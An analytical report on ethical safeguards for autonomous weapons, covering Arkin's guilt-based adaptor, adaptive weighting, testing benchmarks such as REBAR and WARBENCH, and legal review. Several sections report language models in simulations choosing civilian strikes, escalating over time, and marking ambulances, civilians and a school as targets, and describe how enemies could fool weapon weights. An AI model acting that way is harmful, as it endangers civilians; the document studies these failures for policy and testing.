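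Weights may also be the wrong way to model how a person decides. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point to interviews in which many people used rules with thresholds instead of adding up weighted factors. For example, an officer might refuse any strike that risks more than two civilian deaths and otherwise consider only the military value. No fixed set of weights reproduces that rule in every case. Keswani and colleagues also surveyed 150 Americans. For military targeting, most preferred an AI that reasons like a person, provided it was just as accurate. A program with the officer's threshold would be easier to explain, but its decisions would again change suddenly at the cut-off.

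### Keeping a changing weapon predictable

A weapon that can change its value weights may fire using different weights from the ones its engineers approved. A drone with five weights and ten possible settings for each could use any of 100,000 combinations in any situation. An operator who saw it hold fire beside a house in the morning could not assume that it would do the same in the afternoon.

*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for civilian machines, with an environmental monitoring drone as its example. The drone's obligations are divided into hard ethics, which covers the law and safety rules it may never break, and soft ethics, which covers the choices left open within those limits, such as how much to disturb wildlife to get better data. Only the soft preferences would change during a flight.

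The designers could not specify every preference in advance, so they would specify how the drone may acquire, update and apply preferences. The drone would also keep records that link each decision to the preferences and circumstances behind it. Autili and colleagues propose this as a research agenda and offer no working solution. Their open questions include what evidence would be enough to audit such a system, and how it could learn from its surroundings without letting people manipulate it.

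They also want the machine to negotiate between the people it affects, including those who cannot take part directly. For example, a monitoring drone might balance the wishes of conservationists and local residents. A weapon can hardly negotiate with the people it targets, and nearby residents would have only seconds to respond, if they knew about the weapon at all.

A simpler approach is to let the weapon switch only among a few sets of weights that people have already examined, perhaps one for open country and one for towns. The weapon could select the set by its location on a map, so the operator would know the setting in advance. This gives up most of the flexibility of adaptive weighting, but people can check three sets far more easily than 100,000.

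### Guilt that can only restrict the weapon

The ethical adaptor in Arkin's design adapts in one direction. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, give the weapon a number that they call guilt, while stressing that the machine feels nothing. It works as follows:

1. Before a strike, the ethical governor estimates the harm to civilians and their property.
2. After the strike, the weapon assesses the actual harm, using its sensors and reports from people on the ground.
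3. If the harm was significantly worse than the estimate, guilt rises. Criticism from operators can raise it too.
4. Each class of weapon has a guilt threshold, and the most destructive class has the lowest. When guilt passes a threshold, the adaptor switches that class off for the rest of the mission.
5. At the maximum, the adaptor switches everything off. The aircraft can still watch and report, but it cannot fire again until people have reviewed the mission.

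In a simulated mission, an unmanned helicopter bombed an enemy unit after estimating that no civilians would be harmed. Ground forces then found two dead civilians and a badly damaged building nearby. The adaptor added 1 point for each death, 50 because civilian casualties were one level above the permitted level, and 25 because damage to buildings was also one level too high. It multiplied the total of 77 by 0.75 because the mission was of medium importance. The resulting guilt value of 57.75 switched off the bombs. The helicopter attacked its next target with Hellfire missiles and killed more civilians than estimated. This raised its guilt value to the maximum of 100, which disarmed it completely.

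Guilt never falls during a mission. An operator can override the adaptor, but must explicitly accept responsibility and face an outside review.

The design has clear limits. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the numbers arbitrarily. The adaptor reacts only after people have died, and only if somebody notices. In the simulation, ground forces found the bodies, so the deaths might never have counted if the radio had been jammed. Deaths that the governor predicted and accepted add no guilt by themselves, however many there are. Although guilt can only rise, the adaptor favours the mission over civilians when the mission is important, because the multiplier drops to 0.5. The same strike would then add 38.5 points, and it would take three such strikes to disarm the helicopter instead of two.

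Designers could apply the one-way principle directly to value weights. Suppose the convoy drone starts with equal weights on the lives of crew and residents. Firing scores −1.5 and holding fire scores −2.0, so it fires. If it then detects signs that its estimates of who is indoors are unreliable, it may raise the weight on residents to 1.5. Firing now scores −2.25, so the drone holds fire. It cannot lower the weight again until a person resets it.

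This makes checking much easier. If the weapon can only fire or hold fire, any strike that passes with the higher weight would also have passed with the original one. Later changes can only remove strikes, so engineers can concentrate on the drone's setting at takeoff. The guarantee weakens when the weapon can choose among several ways to attack. Switching off the helicopter's bombs led it to fire missiles it would not otherwise have used, and those also killed civilians.

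Like a strict veto, one-way adaptation can leave a force's own people unprotected. A drone that disarms itself after one bad strike cannot defend the convoy for the rest of the journey, however serious the next attack is.

### What an enemy could exploit

An enemy can manipulate the weights through any input that changes them. With the entropy formula, doubling the variance of force protection in Scenario 1 from 7 to 14 lowers its weight from 0.54 to just under 0.46. Scenario 2 then wins, even though the averages are unchanged. An enemy might produce this effect with decoys that look dangerous at some moments and harmless at others.

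A weapon that lowers the weight on civilians when its own side is in danger is more worrying. An enemy could fake the radio traffic of a large attack beside a crowded building, provoke a strike and film the result. One-way adaptation prevents this because no false alarm can make the weapon less careful. An enemy could still stage civilian deaths after a strike, or feed in false reports of them, to raise the guilt score until the weapon disarms itself. That would be less harmful to the people living nearby, but soldiers who depend on the weapon could die.

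### Who may change the weights

Someone always decides how much civilian lives count, even when a formula appears to. In the Canberra method, the person who approves the scales decides. With a steered language model, the decision comes from the person whose values the model copies, or from the company that trained it if nobody specifies values. If each drone copied its own officer's values, two drones above the same street could treat the same family differently because different officers launched them.

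Commanders could keep control by setting a starting weight and a permitted range for each value. Within that range, the machine could adjust its weights only towards restraint, and a named person would have to approve any change towards less restraint. The machine would record its weights each time it fired or held fire. If it lost contact with its commanders, it would keep its current weights or become more cautious.

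The machine must still apply the hard constraints that protect ambulances and people of doubtful status before it weighs anything. It can then use the weights to choose only between lawful options, such as which route to fly, how long to watch a target, or how much risk to the drone to accept in order to spare a house.

Proportionality belongs partly to each side of this division. It is a legal duty, but applying it means weighing civilian harm against military advantage. The Canberra example treats it as one attribute among others, so a scenario with a high score for force protection can rank first despite a low score for proportionality. If a weapon lowers the weight on civilian harm in mid-flight, it will treat more harm as proportionate and therefore lawful. A person should set the limit on acceptable harm relative to military advantage before launch, and the machine should only be able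 to tighten it.

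## How can these mechanisms be tested before deployment?

A rule that lets the machine tighten a limit but never loosen it protects people only if the software follows it. Engineers can check this before deployment in a simulator, on a test range and, for some properties, by mathematical proof. They should look for different things depending on the remedy.

### What each remedy has to show

A checker such as the ethical governor can approve a wrongful attack or block a lawful one. Testers need to measure both error rates, because a checker that vetoed every attack would never approve a wrongful one. A good way to do this is to use pairs of scenes that differ in one detail. Adding a red cross to a military truck should turn approval into a veto, while repainting the truck should not change the decision.

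Testers should run each pair twice, once with the true facts supplied and once with only camera images. If the checker protects the ambulance in the first run but not in the second, the fault is in its perception, not its rules. Testers should also count how often the checker and the targeting program fail on the same scene, since shared errors defeat the purpose of a second program.

A weapon has to defer in the right cases and early enough for its operator to answer. Suppose testers stage 40 hard cases and the convoy drone refers 36 (90%) to its operator. If 12 of those requests leave too little time to answer, only 24 of the 40 cases (60%) produced a usable request. Testers should make many drones ask at once, because staging one case at a time would not reveal queues. They should also cut the radio link to see whether the drone follows its default action. Real operators need to answer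 the requests, since a timely request achieves little if the operator approves half of the unlawful targets, as the Australian cadets did with blurred footage.

With adaptive weighting, testers must show that the weights stay within their approved ranges and that every setting in those ranges is acceptable. If the weapon compares two weighted sums, they can test only the corners of the permitted region, where each weight is at its minimum or maximum, because the advantage of firing over holding fire is always greatest at a corner. Five weights give 32 corners. If holding fire scores higher at all 32 in a given scene, it scores higher at every setting in between.

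That check assumes fixed estimates of the consequences, so testers must repeat it for many scenes. They should also feed the weapon false readings to try to push its weights out of range. Finally, they should show it the same scene early and late in a patrol, because the weights may have changed.

### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical difficulty

Passing a thousand test cases means little if all of them were easy. In January 2024 DARPA, the agency behind the triage research, announced a programme to measure how hard cases are. Its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), asked for benchmarks of the ethical difficulty of a military task and the readiness of an autonomous weapon to perform it. The programme does not build weapons, and it is unrelated to the ASIMOV benchmark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks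 for Semantic Safety* (2025), which tests robots on dilemmas, some of them from science fiction.

ASIMOV is modeled on technology readiness levels, a scale engineers have used since the 1970s to describe how mature an invention is. A weapon would get a similar level for each of the Pentagon's five principles for AI, which the Korean formula includes. Testers would read the weapon's intermediate reasoning as well as its final decision, through "test ports" in its software. DARPA also suggested sorting decisions into ethical true and false positives and negatives, which would distinguish wrongful strikes from needless restraint.

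DARPA planned two phases of 12 months each. A benchmark should measure 80% of the cases it was meant to cover by the end of the first phase and 95% by the end of the second. The target for repeatability rose from 68% to 95%, but the call defines repeatability in two ways. In its table, repeatability is how often the benchmark returns the *correct* level, while in its worked example it is how often slightly different versions of a scenario get the *same* score, so that 30 matches out of 50 make 60%. A benchmark that always returned the same wrong level would score 0% by the first definition and 100% by the second.

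By December 2024, DARPA (2024) had hired seven contractors, including the arms makers Lockheed Martin and RTX, the software company Kitware, and the University of New South Wales, the source of the automatic weighting formulas in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

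Philosophers also expressed doubts to The New Republic. Peter Asaro, of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, objected that ethics isn't quantitative and that people develop moral character by living with their mistakes. A member of a rejected team found it absurd to pay a weapons maker to work out the ethics of AI weapons. A government team evaluates the contractors' benchmarks and a separate group advises on ethics and law, which partly addresses that complaint. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, defended the programme more modestly, saying it would be useful to show whether or not a computer can capture ethics. DARPA had requested $5 million for the programme in 2024, with $22 million to follow in 2025.

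The programme's current status is unclear. Arizona State University's *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) announced the university's share of the work in January 2025, so two full phases would end around the end of 2026. But the second phase was optional, and DARPA's web page for the programme, *ASIMOV*, gives its aims but no results or end date.

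### How REBAR scores a drone

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, May 2026) presents a working benchmark of this kind, the Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness. It probably comes from Kitware's part of ASIMOV, since DARPA funded it, Kitware staff co-wrote the paper, and the benchmark uses readiness levels and test ports. It runs on Falcon, a photorealistic simulator that the contractor CoVar also uses for ASIMOV, according to Military Embedded Systems.

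REBAR breaks each of the five principles down into observables, which a program can read from the simulator's logs. It first divides a principle into key attributes, such as object detection, and then divides each attribute into behaviours, such as detecting the objects that matter for the task. Each behaviour has its own observables, such as whether the drone detected a particular vehicle. The researchers defined 43 attributes, 121 behaviours and 135 observables, and they describe this work as very labour-intensive.

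Each observable has a table of factors that make it harder to achieve. These are some of the values in the researchers' example, which concerns recognising vehicles from the air:

| Difficulty rating | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours from solar noon | 0 | 0.89 | 3.56 | 8 |
| Rain level | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Fog level | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Altitude in metres | 500 | 1,100 | 2,900 | 6,000 |

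The difficulty of a setting is the *lowest* rating among its factors. A flight at 3,000 metres, five hours from noon, with a fog level of 2 and a rain level of 1, is rated 20 because the light rain has the lowest rating. This rule is meant to avoid giving the drone too much credit for a success.

Under the rule, a drone that searches from 6,000 metres, eight hours from noon and in the thickest fog gets a rating of only 10 if it isn't raining. If it misses the vehicle, the results show a failure at the easiest level.

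In each run, the drone passes or fails each observable. A pass earns a score equal to the difficulty, with a small adjustment for how well the drone did. A failure earns no score but lowers the *confidence*, which is the share of observables the drone passed. An attribute takes the lowest score among the observables that the drone passed. In the researchers' example, an attribute depends on three observables with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80:

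| | Result | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Passes all three | 30 | 100% |
| Run 2 | Fails the one rated 30 | 50 | 67% |
| Average | | 40 | 83% |

Failing the easiest task gave the drone a higher score than two perfect runs, which would have averaged 30. Diller and colleagues accept this because the confidence drops at the same time, but a buyer who compared two weapons by score alone could choose the worse one.

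High overall confidence can also hide a consistent failure. If a drone passed 134 observables in every run but always failed the one that tests whether it holds back near civilians, its overall confidence would be about 99%, assuming each observable counts once. A military that treats such restraint as a hard constraint should therefore set a separate pass mark for it.

### What REBAR found

The researchers tested a small drone that searched an area for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and reported what it found. They ran it in 215 simulation settings across 12 levels of difficulty. The settings varied the direction of approach, how well the objects were concealed, how many civilians there were and how near they were. The values listed in the paper allow only 72 combinations (4 × 2 × 3 × 3), so the settings must also have differed in some other way, perhaps in where the simulator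 placed objects.

The drone classified civilians and enemies and detected objects well, and it usually completed its mission. But there was low confidence that it would avoid marking targets near bystanders, even in settings rated low in difficulty. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

That conclusion is sound, though a setting rated "low difficulty" may still be hard. The factor with the lowest difficulty sets the rating, so a setting with civilians close to the target could count as easy if some other factor was easy.

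The drone could evidently recognise civilians, but it may have had no rule telling it to hold back when they were present. The researchers' listed conditions for engaging a target include enough detection confidence, views from several angles and consistent labels from frame to frame, but none concerns bystanders. In that case, REBAR would have detected a missing rule, which is useful, but it would not have tested judgement in a dilemma. The published results also provide no evidence about deferral, because none of the five attributes measures whether the drone asks a person for help.

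### Hard to see or hard to judge?

Rain, fog and altitude make a vehicle harder to see. This has some ethical relevance, because uncertainty about facts is one source of ethical ambiguity and a force must do what it can to verify its targets. But poor visibility can also make the right decision simpler, because a drone must not strike if it can't tell whether a person is a civilian.

The example table would rate some cases backwards. The rocket launcher in the farmyard gets the lowest rating when seen from 500 metres at noon on a clear day, although people disagree about whether to strike it. An enemy warship alone at sea gets a rating of 100 if the drone looks for it from 6,000 metres, eight hours from noon, in the heaviest rain and fog, although the only difficulty is recognising it. According to DARPA's call for proposals, the aim was to understand how weapons reason about ethical situations,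 not how well they detect objects, so the weather factors mostly measure the wrong thing. The number and nearness of civilians are better measures because they affect how much harm a strike would do.

REBAR includes a way to separate perceptual difficulty from ethical difficulty. Testers can replace the drone's vision with perfect information about where everything is. If the drone still marks targets beside bystanders, bad weather can't explain the error. The researchers describe this option but report no results from it.

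Testers could also rate ethical difficulty directly by giving several military lawyers the complete facts of each scene and recording how often they disagree. They would rate visibility separately. CoVar is trying another approach, which Space Daily describes as a "mathematics of ethics". It represents the scenario and the commander's intent as a network of linked facts and derives a difficulty rating from the network. Unlike a table of weather conditions, such a network could record that a vehicle is parked beside a home.

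### Language models in simulated wars

Militaries are also trying out language models as planning aids. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 in October 2025. In each simulation, six fictional countries, all controlled by the same model, went through 14 turns of a crisis. Every turn, each country chose three actions from a list of 30. Five of the actions were strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Each model played 30 simulations, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

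Drinkall uses two measures of legal risk, the average number of civilian strikes and the average number of dual-use strikes per simulation. The two measures of moral risk are the average number of civilian deaths expected from each of these strikes and the number expected from the worst strike in each simulation. The death estimates come from three historical attacks for each type of target and range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area.

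| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any civilian strike | 67% | about 33% | 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |
| Expected deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Expected deaths per strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

All three models became more destructive as the crisis went on, which a single-question test would miss. Llama 3.1 chose significantly more civilian strikes than Gemini 2.5, but GPT-4o did not differ reliably from either. The models' rates of dual-use strikes did not differ significantly.

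Poor target recognition cannot explain these choices, because the list named each target. However, half of the listed actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged violence. Longer simulations are also more likely to include a civilian strike, because even a rare error becomes likely over a long campaign. Each simulation involved 252 choices (six countries choosing three actions in each of 14 turns), so Llama's average of 3.47 civilian strikes is about 1.4% of its choices.

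### Newer models

Newer models have superseded all three. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine models in January and February 2026, including GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. It measured how often their recommendations complied with the law of armed conflict in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places disguised. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 92%, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85%. Three small models that can run on a laptop scored between 31% and 38.5%.

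Models that identified the relevant legal limits more often also complied more often, which suggests that many violations probably came from overlooking a rule. A supplementary algorithm that reminds the model of the right rule at the right moment may therefore help. Refusals were a poor sign of safety. The commercial models refused all the scenarios linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar.

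Three language models graded the answers by majority vote, using checklists from three experts in military law. All three models were also being tested, so each voted on its own answers, which is a weakness in the grading.

The most recent models still mark people as targets when they should not. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (November 2026) describes tests on drone images from a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine. Models marked civilians and ambulances as targets, and often did the same with surrendering or incapacitated soldiers. In real satellite images of Minab, Iran, many marked an elementary school beside a military complex as a target. An American strike on that school in February 2026 killed more than 150 civilians.

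In another of Vals AI's tests, models reported whether they saw people in drone images, and a strike followed each positive report. Most models kept reporting after seeing images of the casualties. GPT-6 Astra went through all 30 locations, and 20 of its reports led to an image of the aftermath. Vals AI did not measure targeting accuracy or legal compliance, so its findings cannot show whether these models are better or worse than Drinkall's.

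All three studies tested models without a checker or an operator. To test a remedy, engineers would have to run the same model on the same cases with and without it. Drinkall's simulation would be too easy a test, because a checker could prevent every civilian strike by deleting five items from the list, which would not show that it could recognise a hospital from the air.

### How many error-free trials are enough?

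Suppose a checker has protected the ambulance in every trial so far. If its true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can rule out an error rate of *p* with 95% confidence once this probability falls to 0.05. For small error rates, that takes about 3 ÷ *p* trials:

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free trials needed (95% confidence) | Error-free trials needed (99% confidence) |
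|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

Testers need 2,995 trials without an error to show that the checker's error rate is below 1 in 1,000, or about 4,740 if it makes one error. Even if the checker made no errors in 215 trials, the number of settings in the REBAR test, the result would be compatible with an error rate of 1.4%.

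Only trials with an ambulance count towards these totals. If one vehicle in 500 on a simulated patrol is an ambulance, testers would need about 1.5 million vehicles to get 2,995 trials by chance, so they should add ambulances to the scenes. The trials must also be independent. A thousand images of the same ambulance in the same street mostly repeat one trial, because a checker that misreads the first will probably misread the rest.

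### What more trials cannot settle

The calculation applies only to the kinds of situation the testers sampled. Testers cannot cover every combination of features in a scene, and they may leave out a feature that matters in a war. If no tester thought of families sheltering in a petrol station, a million simulated patrols would not show how the weapon would handle that case. High coverage in DARPA's sense doesn't solve this, because it is a share of the cases the designers chose to include.

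A measured error rate is unreliable against an enemy who adapts, even in situations that testers included. Suppose a drone mistakes one truck in 10,000 for a civilian vehicle because of an unusual paint pattern. If the enemy discovers the pattern and paints it on every truck, the drone will be wrong every time. DARPA's call for proposals lists enemy deception among the complications that should make test scenarios harder. A military can also pay a team to attack its weapon before the enemy does, but the team will find only the tricks it thinks of. Diller and colleagues also acknowledge that a simulation cannot measure how well a weapon resists physical tampering.

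Testers also need correct answers to grade against, and in some cases people dispute what those are. Li and colleagues' experts turned proportionality into a checklist that compares expected advantage with expected harm. The checklist makes grading more consistent, but it still contains the disputed judgement. If testers mark a strike on the rocket launcher in the farmyard as correct because six of ten lawyers favour it, passing the test shows only that the weapon's choice matches the majority view. Testers can still check the procedure in such cases, including whether the drone removed unlawful options, referred the decision in time and gave the operator both sides of the ethical conflict.

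### Testing again after every change

A test result applies to the version that engineers tested. Li and colleagues show how much a seemingly technical change can matter. They compressed the three small models by storing each internal number in 4 bits instead of 16, which helps a model fit on the limited hardware of a drone or a vehicle. Legal compliance fell sharply:

| Model | 16-bit version | 4-bit version |
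|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 14.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 7.5% |

These models were unfit for such decisions even before compression, and larger ones may lose less when compressed. Still, a manufacturer that tested the full version and installed the compressed one would have no valid test result for the weapon it delivered. The compressed models were also still too slow, taking 17 to 20 seconds per decision on average and meeting a five-second limit in fewer than 15% of scenarios.

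New sensors, maps, rules of engagement or training data can change a weapon's decisions. After each change, engineers should repeat a fixed set of old cases, including every past failure, to see whether anything has become worse. They also need new cases that the developers have never seen, because developers can adjust a program until it passes a familiar test. The count of error-free trials starts again from zero unless the engineers can prove that the change does not affect the checker. If monthly updates each reset the count, showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 every time would take about 36,000 trials a year, which is feasible in a simulator but hardly on a test range.

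Engineers don't need to retest adaptive weights each time the weights change, provided they have already tested the whole permitted range. Widening that range does require a new test, even if the code is unchanged. National approval rules determine whether the changed weapon also needs a new legal review, but the old test results are out of date either way.

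## Do law and ethics permit a machine to decide at all?

No treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class. A state that has tested such a weapon must still work out whether it can use the weapon lawfully, and its own policies may require more than the law does. Some critics think no test or review could be enough, because a machine should not decide to kill a person, however well it performs.

### Legal review of new weapons

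Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the treaty that contains the presumption of civilian status, requires any member state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider normal, expected use, so a rifle passes even though a soldier could murder someone with it. They ask whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether a user can direct it at a specific military target, and whether a treaty already bans it.

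Software that selects targets makes the review harder. Reviewers can measure a rifle's accuracy and leave distinction to the soldier, but with the convoy drone, distinction depends partly on the classifier, so they need to know how often and where it mistakes a van for a military vehicle. Article 36 sets no acceptable error rate and doesn't require a state to publish its findings or let outsiders check them, so one state may approve a weapon that another would reject.

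The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, though American policy requires legal reviews anyway. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* (2006) advises states to repeat the review when a modification alters a weapon's function. Software that lets the drone lower the weight on civilian harm would probably count as such a modification.

### The American directive

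The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 is a policy, not a law. The official in charge of its last revision told Breaking Defense, a defence news site, in January 2023 that it prohibits no particular weapon. But it does require realistic testing. It also requires a weapon to break off an attack or get further input from an operator if it cannot complete the attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended.

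That rule covers the commander's limits but not moral difficulty. If the rocket launcher in the farmyard were in the right area at the right time, the rule would not require a person to approve the strike. Whether a person should consider such a strike depends on what counts as an "appropriate" level of human judgement, which the directive leaves open.

The deputy defence secretary can waive most of the senior officials' review of autonomous weapons "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense. Around the time of the 2023 revision, no weapon appeared to have gone through the review. Either no proposed weapon had required review, or those that did had received waivers.

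The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to its rules. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before this. The policy could therefore change several times while a weapon approved under an earlier version is still in use.

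The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, but it also calls for agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week later to warn against a rushed rewrite. One of his concerns is that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally restricts or revokes American access to its bases. The enemy would then gain more by causing the mistake than by destroying the weapon.

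Another clause could affect supplementary algorithms because it bars companies from being able to prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. A veto that only the manufacturer could switch off would seem to break this rule, while a veto under military control would not. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in early 2026, after it refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

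The directive doesn't require a human operator to be in the loop, although a Pentagon official told the news outlet NOTUS that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also describes a Senate bill that would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill would turn this phrase from the directive into law, but neither document defines it.

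### What states decided in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Their review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. Instead, a group of government experts will draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding.

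The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law covers these weapons. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate.

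The outcome creates no new duties for states. Even if the experts finish on time, a binding protocol would apply only to the states that join it. Supporters could also negotiate elsewhere, which is how the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines came about after talks under the same convention had produced weaker rules. However, the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban.

JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes the treaty the ICRC wants, which would ban two kinds of autonomous weapons. The first is weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict, because of their design or because of how they change during use. The second is weapons that target people. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons if their targets, area, duration and surroundings were limited and people could intervene in time.

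The second prohibition has had less success with governments. Twelve days after the conference, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, called on states to revisit a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

Opponents of a ban argue that a state that gives up autonomy may lose to one that doesn't, because aircraft that need a person's approval for every shot cannot fight if an enemy jams their radio links. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, is a prominent advocate of uncrewed combat aircraft, which he sees as a way to enlarge an outnumbered air force.

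This is a strong argument for autonomous weapons that shoot down missiles or attack warships at sea, and the ICRC's proposals would not rule those out. It is weaker for a drone above a village. Military need can count towards the advantage of an attack, but it does not remove the duty to verify the target. The argument also rests on the assumption that the only alternative to autonomous attack is losing, but a convoy that loses its link can sometimes stop, turn back or defend itself with its own guns.

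The practical objection that the ban would be hard to verify is more difficult to answer. A drone that needs approval and one that doesn't may differ only in software, and a military could switch from one to the other overnight. Inspectors can count landmines, but they can't easily tell which program a drone will run in a war.

### What the rules would require of each remedy

None of these texts mentions supplementary algorithms or value weights, so their requirements have to be inferred. For the three remedies they would probably include the following:

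| Remedy | Article 36 review | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC's proposed treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplementary algorithm | Review the weapon with the checker on, and also with it off if anyone may override it | Show that it resists an enemy's attempts to fool it | No checker makes a weapon that targets people acceptable |
| Deferral | Review the default action and the planned number of weapons per operator | Give operators controls and status information that they can readily understand | The person must be able to intervene in time |
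| Adaptive weighting | Review every permitted setting, and repeat the review if the range widens | Retest when machine learning changes how the weapon operates | Users must be able to predict the effects, whatever the weights |

The deferral row shows how a review can become outdated without any change to the weapon. Suppose reviewers approve the drone on the assumption that each operator supervises four drones. If a commander later assigns nineteen to each operator, requests may wait ten minutes, as in the earlier queueing example. Most of the human judgement that the reviewers relied on would then be gone.

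Adaptive weighting is the hardest approach to reconcile with these rules. Reviewers can examine a few approved sets of weights, but if the drone learns new ones during a war, they have no fixed weapon to examine, and the drone may fall under the ICRC's first prohibition.

### Whether a machine may target a person

The ICRC's case for the second prohibition is an argument from human dignity, which applies even when the weapon makes no mistake. If a drone correctly identified an enemy soldier whom the law permits it to kill, an ICRC expert quoted by JURIST would still object that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

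In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz (2026) traces "responsibility" to a Latin word for pledging something in return, and concludes that it describes a relationship between people. Those affected by force must count as humans in that relationship, not as data points. On this view, a soldier is entitled to have the decision to kill him made by someone who could recognise him as a person and hold back.

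Much ordinary warfare fails this standard. An artillery crew that shells a trench at night never considers any of the soldiers in it. Somebody at least decided to attack the people in that trench, as a defender of the dignity argument could point out, but a commander who sends an autonomous drone there for ten minutes makes the same decision. Weapons differ in how much the person who launches them knows about who will die. A commander who sends a drone to search a province for three days knows very little. The dignity argument therefore supports strict limits on time and area more clearly than a complete ban.

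Another difficulty is that the ban would cover a weapon that targets soldiers on foot but probably not one that targets tanks, although people die inside tanks as well. The convoy drone targets vehicles, so it might be subject only to the ICRC's limits on using such weapons near civilians. There are good practical reasons for this distinction. A sensor is far more likely to mistake a farmer for a soldier than a tractor for a tank, and a soldier on foot can surrender in ways that a machine may miss. But these reasons concern errors, and an argument from dignity was supposed to hold even if the weapon made none.

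### Would machines break the law less often?

Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, has long argued that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait longer before shooting. It feels no fear or anger and can't take revenge for a dead friend. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect.

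A serious objection to the dignity argument is that a civilian shot by an angry soldier is not treated with dignity either. If machines killed far fewer civilians than soldiers do, insisting on human killers would mean letting more civilians die so that those who would have died anyway were killed by a person.

Nobody knows whether machines would do so, and nobody has published a comparison of soldiers and autonomous weapons in the same combat situations. The best language model in Li and colleagues' tests complied with the law in 92% of written scenarios, but models in Vals AI's image tests marked ambulances as targets. The Australian cadets often shot unarmed strangers. These results come from different tasks, so they do not show whether soldiers or machines are safer.

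A lower error rate could also come with more deaths. If soldiers carry out 100 strikes and 5% are wrongful, there are five wrongful strikes. If machines make 1,000 strikes possible and 2% are wrongful, there are twenty. Strikes on that scale are plausible. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 American attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, although it helped with planning and was not acting as an autonomous weapon. Gallego told the same outlet that making it easier to kill people makes it easier to go to war. Schwarz similarly thinks people should ask whether present choices will lead to a more violent future, not only whether each weapon complies with the law.

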